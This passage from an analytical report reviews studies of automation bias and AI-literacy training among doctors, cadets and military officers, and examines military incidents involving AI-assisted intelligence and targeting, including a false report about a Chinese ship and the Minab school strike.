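Of the 318 overrides, 276 (87 per cent) would be of safe advice because, as with Copenhagen's false alerts, safe cases greatly outnumber unsafe ones. In the experiment, where a third of the advice was unsafe, most overrides were justified.

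The 276 needless overrides may do little harm. Nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient with sepsis, and the doctors in Festor and colleagues' study prescribed very different doses from the same information. A doctor who stops a safe recommendation gives another dose, which may be just as good. Overriding at these rates is better than letting every recommendation through if a needless override does less than about 15 per cent of the harm that a justified one prevents (42 divided by 276). If only 1 per cent of the recommendations were unsafe, that threshold would fall to about 3 per cent.

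Other needless overrides could harm patients. A hospital would buy such a system hoping it would prescribe better than doctors, so some of its best advice would look odd to them, and they would be especially likely to override it. Festor and colleagues discuss this dilemma, but a simulation with invented advice cannot measure how much harm such overrides would do. In some other jobs, rejecting the advice means doing nothing. A dispatcher who rejects a true cardiac arrest alert may delay resuscitation and has no equally good alternative.

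These rates would probably change in real use. A doctor who sees a dangerous dose for one patient in three has good reason to stay suspicious. After months of almost entirely sound advice, the same doctor might stop fewer recommendations, both safe and unsafe. As an invented example, if doctors stopped only 10 per cent of safe recommendations and 50 per cent of unsafe ones, needless overrides would fall from 276 to 95, but the number of unsafe doses that got through would rise from eight to 25. A manager who looked only at the number of overrides might well think things had improved.

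### Recording an answer first

In Festor and colleagues' simulation, every doctor chose a dose before seeing the AI system's recommendation. This procedure, called independent-first judgement, is a common suggestion for reducing automation bias, because it makes people think about the case before the machine's answer can sway them. The simulation cannot show whether the procedure helped, because no doctor saw the recommendation first.

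Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the procedure with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. Half gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and half saw the advice first. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. During the study, its advice was correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

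The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten recordings to 58 per cent in the last ten. Answering first had no overall benefit. In the last ten recordings, people who had answered first were right 52 per cent of the time and the others 65 per cent, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. There were only 24 people in each group and their scores varied widely, so this difference may be due to chance.

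Participants' first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but their final answers got worse, so they were giving up correct answers for the system's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

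People also rejected correct advice. In the first ten recordings, the system was right 90 per cent of the time, and people would have done better by always following it than they did by using their own judgement as well.

Heart sounds are harder to judge than the doses in the Imperial simulation. An intensive care doctor can be fairly certain that a drastic overdose is wrong, but someone who is unsure whether they heard a murmur has little reason to trust their own judgement over a system with a reported accuracy of 96 per cent. Recording an answer first probably helps most when people have good grounds for that answer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest testing the procedure again with people trained for the supervising role. The procedure could also give a command centre a record of how accurate staff are without the tool.

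### Twenty hours of AI training

Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether errors deliberately inserted into AI advice could mislead doctors trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, whose journal version appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

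Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ready-made recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional reference sources. Half the doctors had access to the chatbot's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps.

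| | Error-free advice (22 doctors) | Errors in three of six cases (22 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| **Average score for diagnostic reasoning** | 84.9 per cent | 73.3 per cent |
| **Average score for the final diagnosis** | 90.5 per cent | 76.1 per cent |

After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for the final diagnosis. The effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger, because half the cases contained no planted error and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted the chatbot.

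Both groups had taken the AI literacy training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial does show that doctors could still be misled by a chatbot's errors after 20 hours of teaching, some of it on how to evaluate a chatbot's answers. A command centre should not treat a certificate from such a course as proof that somebody can supervise a tool.

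The 14-point gap is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because no group worked without the chatbot. A doctor who spotted a wrong recommendation and ignored it would probably still score lower than a doctor who received correct advice. Some of the gap may therefore come from the lack of correct advice rather than from doctors following wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so part of the bias may have little to do with machines. If so, a course that explains how language models work covers only part of the problem. Trainees would also need practice at weighing a confident opinion from any source against the evidence.

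The same review describes a trial in which doctors seem to have made poor use of good advice. Fifty American doctors worked through complex written cases, and half of the doctors used GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little from it. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Training that taught doctors only to be suspicious of a chatbot could lead them to dismiss more correct suggestions.

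### A rating beside each recommendation

In June 2026, the Lahore team reported a second trial, which changed what doctors saw on the screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) calls this method a behavioural nudge, meaning a small change in how people receive information that leaves them free to choose. The trial involved 72 doctors. Each had to have at least ten hours of AI training, including hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content, according to the trial's registry entry of the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

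The doctors again diagnosed six cases, this time with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in three. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other group saw two additional cues:

- The chatbot's overall accuracy on standard medical datasets, at the top of the panel.
- A rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. Three language models each rated their confidence that it was right. The light was red if their average was below the chatbot's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent.

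Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the size of the drop that the planted errors caused in the first trial, although the two trials used different chatbots and doctors. The real benefit could be very small or almost twice as large as the estimate.

Unlike a general warning, the coloured light was meant to show doctors which answers to doubt, and this may be why it helped. The word "nudge" is slightly misleading because the light gave doctors new evidence about the case, in effect a second opinion from three other assessments. The doctors had the light and the overall accuracy figure at the same time, so the trial cannot show whether the figure helped.

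The result contrasts with the Swedish trial, in which dispatchers hardly responded to a two-colour confidence marker. The Lahore doctors also saw a number for each recommendation and knew the chatbot's usual accuracy, which may have made the colours easier to interpret. Red marked the most trustworthy advice in Sweden but the least trustworthy in Lahore. Anyone who moves between two such systems would need to learn what the new colours mean before their first shift.

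The light may have worked better on the planted errors than it would on genuine ones. The researchers had altered the chatbot's recommendations, and other language models would probably detect an answer that differed from their own. They are less likely to detect a genuine mistake that they all tend to make. Such a mistake could get a green light, and a doctor who had learned to rely on the colours might then check it less carefully than if there had been no light. Training on a tool with confidence signals therefore needs some cases in which the signal is wrong.

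### What experience adds

In an experiment mentioned earlier, experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners. For this 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists with little, moderate or extensive experience to assess 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

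| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced (11 people)** | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| **Moderately experienced (11)** | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| **Very experienced (5)** | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the five most experienced radiologists, who averaged over 15 years of experience, still got more than half of the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The moderately experienced radiologists did little better than the beginners, so a few years in the job may offer less protection than a manager would hope.

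When the suggestion was right, all three groups chose another category about a fifth of the time. The most experienced radiologists therefore overrode more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, which is what calibrated reliance requires. A course that achieved the same would be a success. But the most experienced group had only five people, so the result needs repeating. The suggestions were also wrong 30 per cent of the time, far more often than they would be with a system in clinical use.

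A smaller experiment had similar results. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, some of which an AI system had marked wrongly. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only seven when they saw its false marks. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

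Clinicians can also resist wrong advice because they pay little attention to any advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 21 clinicians on written cases of possible autism. When the software was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 67 per cent of the time, while those still in medical training were never right. When the software was right, the fully trained clinicians were right only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the trainees. The fully trained clinicians may have relied on their own opinion throughout. Only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, so the figures could look quite different in a larger group.

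Professionals are also vulnerable when the system fails to mark something. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they detected 71 per cent without it and 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that they looked at these cancers less often and more briefly when they used AI. The intensive care simulation did not test this kind of omission, so its 83 per cent figure gives little indication of how many doctors would notice one.

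A course cannot give staff 15 years of experience, but an employer can assign its most experienced staff to the decisions where wrong advice would do the most damage, and make sure newer staff can reach these colleagues. It can also avoid using an AI tool as a reason to hire less experienced people, who are the most likely to follow the tool's mistakes.

### Trained and untrained clinicians

To measure the effect of AI training, researchers would have to train some doctors and not others, then show both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice. The closest studies have no untrained group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another randomised trial in Pakistan, with 60 doctors. It compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who did not, but all 60 had taken the training.

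Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate with the chatbot and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated its influence higher than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so students seemed to notice that it had changed their minds without knowing whether the change was for the better. This suggests that asking people how much an AI tool influenced them is a poor way to find out whether they use it well. The study had no comparison group that missed the lecture, so we can't tell whether the lecture reduced the number of students who became less accurate.

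*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* tested general practitioners and internists before and after a tailored AI course. The doctors scored higher after the course, but they also had AI to help them in the second test, so the improvement could have come from the course, the AI or both. The researchers considered including a group that would use AI without the course, but decided against it because they expected few doctors to sit two long tests without any teaching. Offering that group the same course after the second test would give its members a reason to stay.

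## West Point cadets in an aircraft identification test

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared two groups whose education in AI differed, whereas the studies of doctors had no untrained comparison group. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identified aircraft with advice from an "AI" or a "human analyst". The comparison group was 702 people in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The researchers chose them from a larger study because, like the cadets, they were 25 or younger and had been to university.

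The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. This result is encouraging but weak evidence that AI training works. The paper's figure for the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, probably measures something else.

### One round of the test

Participants first learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and immediate feedback, then did ten real rounds.

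In an easier round, a cadet has ten seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft. Suppose the cadet correctly answers "friendly". The cadet then reads that an AI algorithm, which has "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, has identified the aircraft as an enemy. The cadet sees the first answer again and gives a final one. A cadet who changes to "enemy" has made a commission error.

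The computer randomly chose one of nine versions of each round. Four had an AI adviser and four had a human analyst. In these eight, the adviser was either extensively tested or "still undergoing testing", and the advice was either right or wrong. In the ninth, the cadet's team could not get in touch, so the first answer stood. The last five rounds were harder, and some hid one of the three features completely. Kahn and colleagues left these out when they counted errors, because participants could not always check the advice against the picture.

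The advice was right or wrong at random and no more accurate than a coin toss, whatever participants were told about testing. They had little chance to notice this because the feedback stopped after the practice rounds.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers in practice** | 77 per cent | 52 per cent |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed** | 3.9 per cent (20 of 516) | 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592) |
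| **Followed AI advice when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment** | 8.3 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
| **Counted as rejecting right AI advice** | 44.4 per cent (229 of 516) | 45.1 per cent (718 of 1,592) |

The adjusted rates are more useful than the rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, because they include only rounds in which the AI was wrong. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets made only 20 of these errors.

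The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with one still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The public hardly responded to either. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, but the cadets switched less often in both.)

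Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets matched their confidence to the system's accuracy. Using the label was sensible, since it was the only information the cadets had about the adviser. But the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others, so the result shows that cadets acted on the label, not that they could tell which advice was good.

### Whether training explains the gap

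The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the result to training, but the research paper says it cannot prove that training was the cause. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that training against automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole.

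There is a reasonable case for training. West Point teaches every cadet the basics of working with AI, and "The Human and the Machine" was its academic theme for the year that ended with the survey. The cadets scored about twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. They were more positive than the public about AI's benefits but more doubtful of its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public leaned towards agreeing.

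However, the study did not assign cadets to receive this education. West Point selects its students, so they may have been harder to mislead before they arrived. The cadets were also more likely to be men and to study science or engineering. They expected to use such systems in their careers, and they earned a little course credit for finishing the survey. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

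The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying an aircraft by its wings does not depend on the date and most people still know little about AI. The first reason is sound, but the second is less convincing. Many people started using chatbots between 2022 and 2025, and someone who has caught a chatbot making things up may be warier of AI without taking a course.

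Skill at the task may also explain the difference between the groups. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so the public's 52 per cent in practice suggests that many of them could barely do the task. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little evidence against the advice, and following it would not be automation bias by Jovchevski and colleagues' definition. If skill does explain the difference, a command centre would gain more from teaching staff to recognise aircraft than from teaching them about AI.

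Kahn and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a regression on 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. They adjusted for AI background (a score combining knowledge, familiarity and experience), trust in AI, practice score, age and sex. The cadets' odds of following the wrong advice were still about 61 per cent lower than the public's (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 19 to 81 per cent). None of the other factors predicted errors.

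AI background did not predict errors, which is a problem for the training explanation, because people who knew more about AI should have made fewer errors if knowledge protected the cadets. Practice scores did not predict errors either, which is just as much a problem for the skill explanation. But both measures are crude. Five practice rounds are too few to measure one person's ability well, and the AI background score relies on two quiz questions and people's own reports. The regression also tested for a straight-line effect of AI background, although an earlier study by two of the same researchers had found a curved one.

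West Point could test the training explanation by randomly choosing which cadets take an AI course first and giving all of them the aircraft test before the second group starts the course. The Berlin experiments assigned people to different training at random, though with far fewer participants.

### What the 45 per cent counts

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in around 45 per cent of trials. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. The figures do not seem to support this conclusion, which would otherwise be an important warning for course designers.

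The paper defines following the advice as changing one's answer to match it. Suppose a cadet answers "friendly", the AI also says "friendly", and the cadet keeps that answer. The cadet has not changed anything, but has not rejected anything either, so the trial should not count. The paper describes a filter that keeps only advice that contradicted the first answer. The number of trials looks too large for such a filter:

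1. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four-ninths of those rounds had AI advice, which gives about 524 trials. The paper analyses 516. For the public, the same sum gives 1,560, and the paper analyses 1,592. These look like all the easier AI trials, including those in which the person and the AI agreed.
2. The advice was right in about half of them, or roughly 258 trials for the cadets and 796 for the public.
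3. The paper counts 229 and 718 trials as rejections of right advice. That is about 89 per cent of the cadets' trials with right advice and 90 per cent of the public's.

Cadets are unlikely to have rejected right advice nine times out of ten, because they had been correct in 77 per cent of practice rounds and right advice would usually have agreed with them. The same reading also fits the other error, following wrong advice. If half the trials had wrong advice, cadets followed it 7.8 per cent of the time and the public 18.0 per cent, very close to the adjusted rates.

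If this is correct, the 45 per cent figure provides almost no information about algorithm aversion. The two groups look alike mainly because half of each group's trials had right advice and most people kept their first answer. The paper's claim that aversion was much more common than automation bias would fail for the same reason. The finding on wrong advice would still hold, because people can switch to a wrong answer only when the advice contradicted a right one.

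The same figures give a rough estimate of whether the AI's advice helped. The cadets changed about 29 wrong answers to right ones (258 minus 229) and 20 right answers to wrong ones. The public changed about 78 wrong answers to right ones and 143 right answers to wrong ones. The 29 and 78 could easily be off by ten or twenty, because random assignment would not have split the trials exactly in half. Still, changing answers clearly made the public less accurate, while it probably left the cadets as accurate as before or slightly more so. The cadets had fewer mistakes to correct, so this is some evidence that they could tell right advice from wrong.

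Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. They could settle this by counting again, using only the trials in which right advice contradicted the first answer. Until then, the experiment is evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but it is unclear how readily cadets accept a correction.

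### When people know a little about AI

The 702 members of the public came from a study of roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected beginners to distrust AI, people with a little knowledge to rely on it too much, and experts to rely on it more appropriately. Psychologists call the middle stage the "beginner's bubble", when people have learned enough to feel confident but don't yet know what they have missed.

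The results followed that pattern. The table shows the estimated chance that someone would change their answer after advice from the AI.

| | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiarity with AI** | 19 per cent | 29 per cent | 22 per cent |
| **Knowledge of AI** | 22 per cent | 25 per cent | 16 per cent |
| **Experience with AI** | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 18 per cent |
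| **All three combined** | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 16 per cent |

These rates count every switch, whether it made the answer better or worse. Horowitz and Kahn also checked how often switches corrected a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches did so at the lowest level of AI background, and nearly 70 per cent did at higher levels. This increase is better evidence of good judgement than the fall in switching, because someone who ignored every message would also have a low switching rate.

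Few participants were at the expert end of the curve. Only 25 of the 9,016 got both knowledge questions completely right, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a combined scale from 0 to 1. AI background explained very little of the variation in who switched. People who got every practice round right switched after 18 per cent of AI messages, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

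The curve compares different people, so it cannot show what happens as one person learns more. If people do follow the curve as they learn, a short introduction to AI could take complete beginners from distrust to over-reliance and leave them there. A command centre that offers only an hour or two of AI literacy training should check afterwards whether staff follow wrong AI advice more often than before.

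### What officers say about trusting AI

Cadets have not yet commanded anyone, so their answers may differ from those of serving officers. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, most of whom had long careers. Each officer rated nine invented military AI systems (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, such as the system's precision, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died.

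On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest death toll than at the lowest.

The officers trusted a system more when it was more precise, as calibrated reliance requires. But they also trusted it more when it was under international regulation. That may be a good reason to approve of a system, but it doesn't help an operator judge whether today's recommendation is right. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Some caution of that kind is healthy, but evidence of a system's accuracy should be able to reduce it.

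Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, another route to becoming an officer. These younger respondents trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission. These results are a reason not to assume that all future officers would do as well as the West Point cadets.

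A related survey by Lushenko (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, found that officers could support adopting AI weapons they did not trust. The gap between support and trust was clearest for battlefield systems with machine oversight. Officers with more education trusted AI less, and Lushenko thinks this may be because specialised knowledge raises more questions about AI. A headquarters should therefore not assume that officers who support a new system will rely on it, or rely on it wisely.

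All three of Lushenko's surveys measured what people said about imaginary systems, and none gave them a right or wrong recommendation to act on. Stated trust can predict behaviour poorly, as it did among the Berlin students.

An Israeli experiment came closer to a real decision. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) had 2,015 military personnel use a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when many civilians might be harmed and disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

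The researchers call this algorithm aversion and report no sign of automation bias. But neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the share of recommended targets that were correct. Hesitating to approve a strike that a machine recommends is a mistake if the target is genuine, but may save lives if it is not. So the experiment shows that these personnel preferred human sources, but not that they were wrong to do so. The detailed information may have helped them judge each target better, or may only have made them more comfortable approving it. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The participants were also not weeks into a war, with hundreds more targets awaiting a decision.

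## Intelligence and targeting staff in the Gaza and Iran wars

Commanders act on reports and target lists that others prepared, so they can mistake an error that an analyst missed for an established fact. AI helped produce some of this material in the wars in Gaza and Iran. Much of what the public knows about the errors comes from journalists' anonymous sources, and AI may not have caused the worst errors.

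### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode for CNN that September. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence:

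1. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot, using intelligence related to the ship's manifest (its list of cargo).
2. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other signals, and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. The military prepared to intercept and board the ship.
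5. Officials took a closer look at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and halted the operation.

Some of these details are better sourced than others. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four anonymous sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", and the second claim is that person's opinion of what China would have done.

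CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. Whether it was depends on what the analyst could see. If the intelligence about the manifest described the cargo, the analyst had evidence against the chatbot's answer and either didn't look at it or deferred to the chatbot. If the intelligence was too vague to settle the question, the analyst may have had no evidence against the answer, but the answer was also unsupported, and the report should have made that clear.

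Training could have helped in either case. An analyst can learn to ask which document supports a chatbot's conclusion, then open that document and check. An instructor can test this habit by planting a conclusion that the documents do not support. The analyst also needed to know that a chatbot's summary of two kinds of intelligence is not evidence that two sources agree. The Patriot crews may have made a similar mistake in 2003, when two batteries reported the same false missile.

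The second use of AI made the error harder for everyone else to catch because it put the chatbot's answer in the format that commanders were used to trusting. They would have questioned the same answer if it had been pasted into an email. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the basis for it.

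Commanders can't apply what they have learned about chatbots to a report if they don't know a chatbot helped write it. A rule requiring analysts to mark AI-generated findings would have helped them more than a course. Schuler reports that military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which does not say how many.

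Lack of time is a weaker excuse here than it was for the Patriot crews, who had about a minute. The military had time to launch aircraft and ready a boarding team, so somebody presumably had time to read the intelligence behind the report. Officials eventually read it, but Keating notes that it is unclear from CNN's account how they discovered the error. A routine check may have caught it, in which case the military needs to run that check earlier, or the military may have been lucky that one person happened to be suspicious.

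### How often chatbots guess

The Maritime Executive writes that the newest models are less likely than older ones to make things up, but can still make mistakes. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The results vary widely between models.

The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate, which is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If the first guesses wrongly on half of the other 40, 20 of its 80 answers are wrong, or 25 per cent. If the second guesses wrongly on one in 20 of them, two of its 62 answers are wrong, or about 3 per cent. An analyst could reasonably treat the second model's answers as good leads, but not the first's.

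The test measures recall of facts, but the analyst had given the chatbot intelligence to work from, so these rates do not show how likely the ship error was. However, they show that experience with one model can mislead staff about another. If an organisation changes the model behind a familiar chat window, its staff need to know about the change and practise again.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, though other counts are lower. The Jerusalem Post, citing The New York Times, reports preliminary findings that the United States was responsible and that the missile was a Tomahawk. US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which labelled the school building as a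 military target.

The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall separating the two appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images reported by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

Reporters have since described several points at which someone could have caught the mistake. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The third comes from Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, and the fourth from Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

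| When | What reportedly happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **2019** | An analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database | Data |
| **Before the strike** | Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database | Human review |
| **Start of the war** | Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date | Command decision |
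| **Last 24 to 48 hours** | Reviewers would normally have checked the target again, and could have asked for software to compare old and new images | Human review, though it is unclear whether anyone asked |

The analyst in 2019 seems to have done the hard part of the job by noticing that the site had changed. A better database would have passed the note on. The existing one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. Training could have helped a little by teaching analysts which tools feed the target database. Bradford's nurses needed the same kind of training when their shortcut for recording transfers made the bed display inaccurate.

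The bypassed warnings are a different problem. Three sources told CNN that officials had been warned repeatedly to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. If so, the commanders rejected correct warnings from their own databases. They apparently did this because they were in a hurry, not because they particularly distrusted the databases, so it would not be algorithm aversion. A lesson on the weaknesses of old data would only have repeated the warnings.

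It would help to know how many targets carried the same warning. Commanders could have rechecked them all if there were only a few, but if most targets carried it, the warning was a poor guide to which were dangerous. Staff would then have needed another way to choose which to recheck first, such as starting with sites close to homes and schools. In an exercise, trainers could give staff more warnings than they have time to resolve, then observe which targets they check first and whether anyone asks to delay a strike.

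Reports also disagree about how much the last reviewers could have known. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. CNN's later reporting suggests that the system contained warnings that gave reason to doubt it. Both accounts could be true if the people who examined the images never saw the warnings, or saw them but had no authority to remove a target.

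The pace of the strikes made it harder to check targets. Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that 1,000 targets were struck on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. The number of reviewers is not public, but if 20 people had each worked 24 hours over the last two days, they would have had about 29 minutes per target. That is enough time for an internet search, which might have found the school's website, but probably too little for a full review of the intelligence.

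The school was in a fixed building that had been on file for years, and almost seven years passed between the analyst's note and the strike, so the pace of operations does not explain why the record was wrong. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command vetted the target.

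### What Maven did

Accounts differ on what part Maven, the US military's targeting platform, played in the Minab strike:

- Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.
- The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.
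- Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets, although it works with Maven to identify points of interest. They thought new technology was an unlikely cause of the error.
- Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the target list. They said that the base would have been on a list that the US had compiled over decades.

These accounts may not conflict. People could have put the base on the list long ago, and Maven could have helped sort the list when the war began. Software that ranks a wrong entry highly makes a strike on it more likely, even if the software did not create the entry. It is unknown whether that happened in Minab. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and in October Keating still described Maven's role as an open question.

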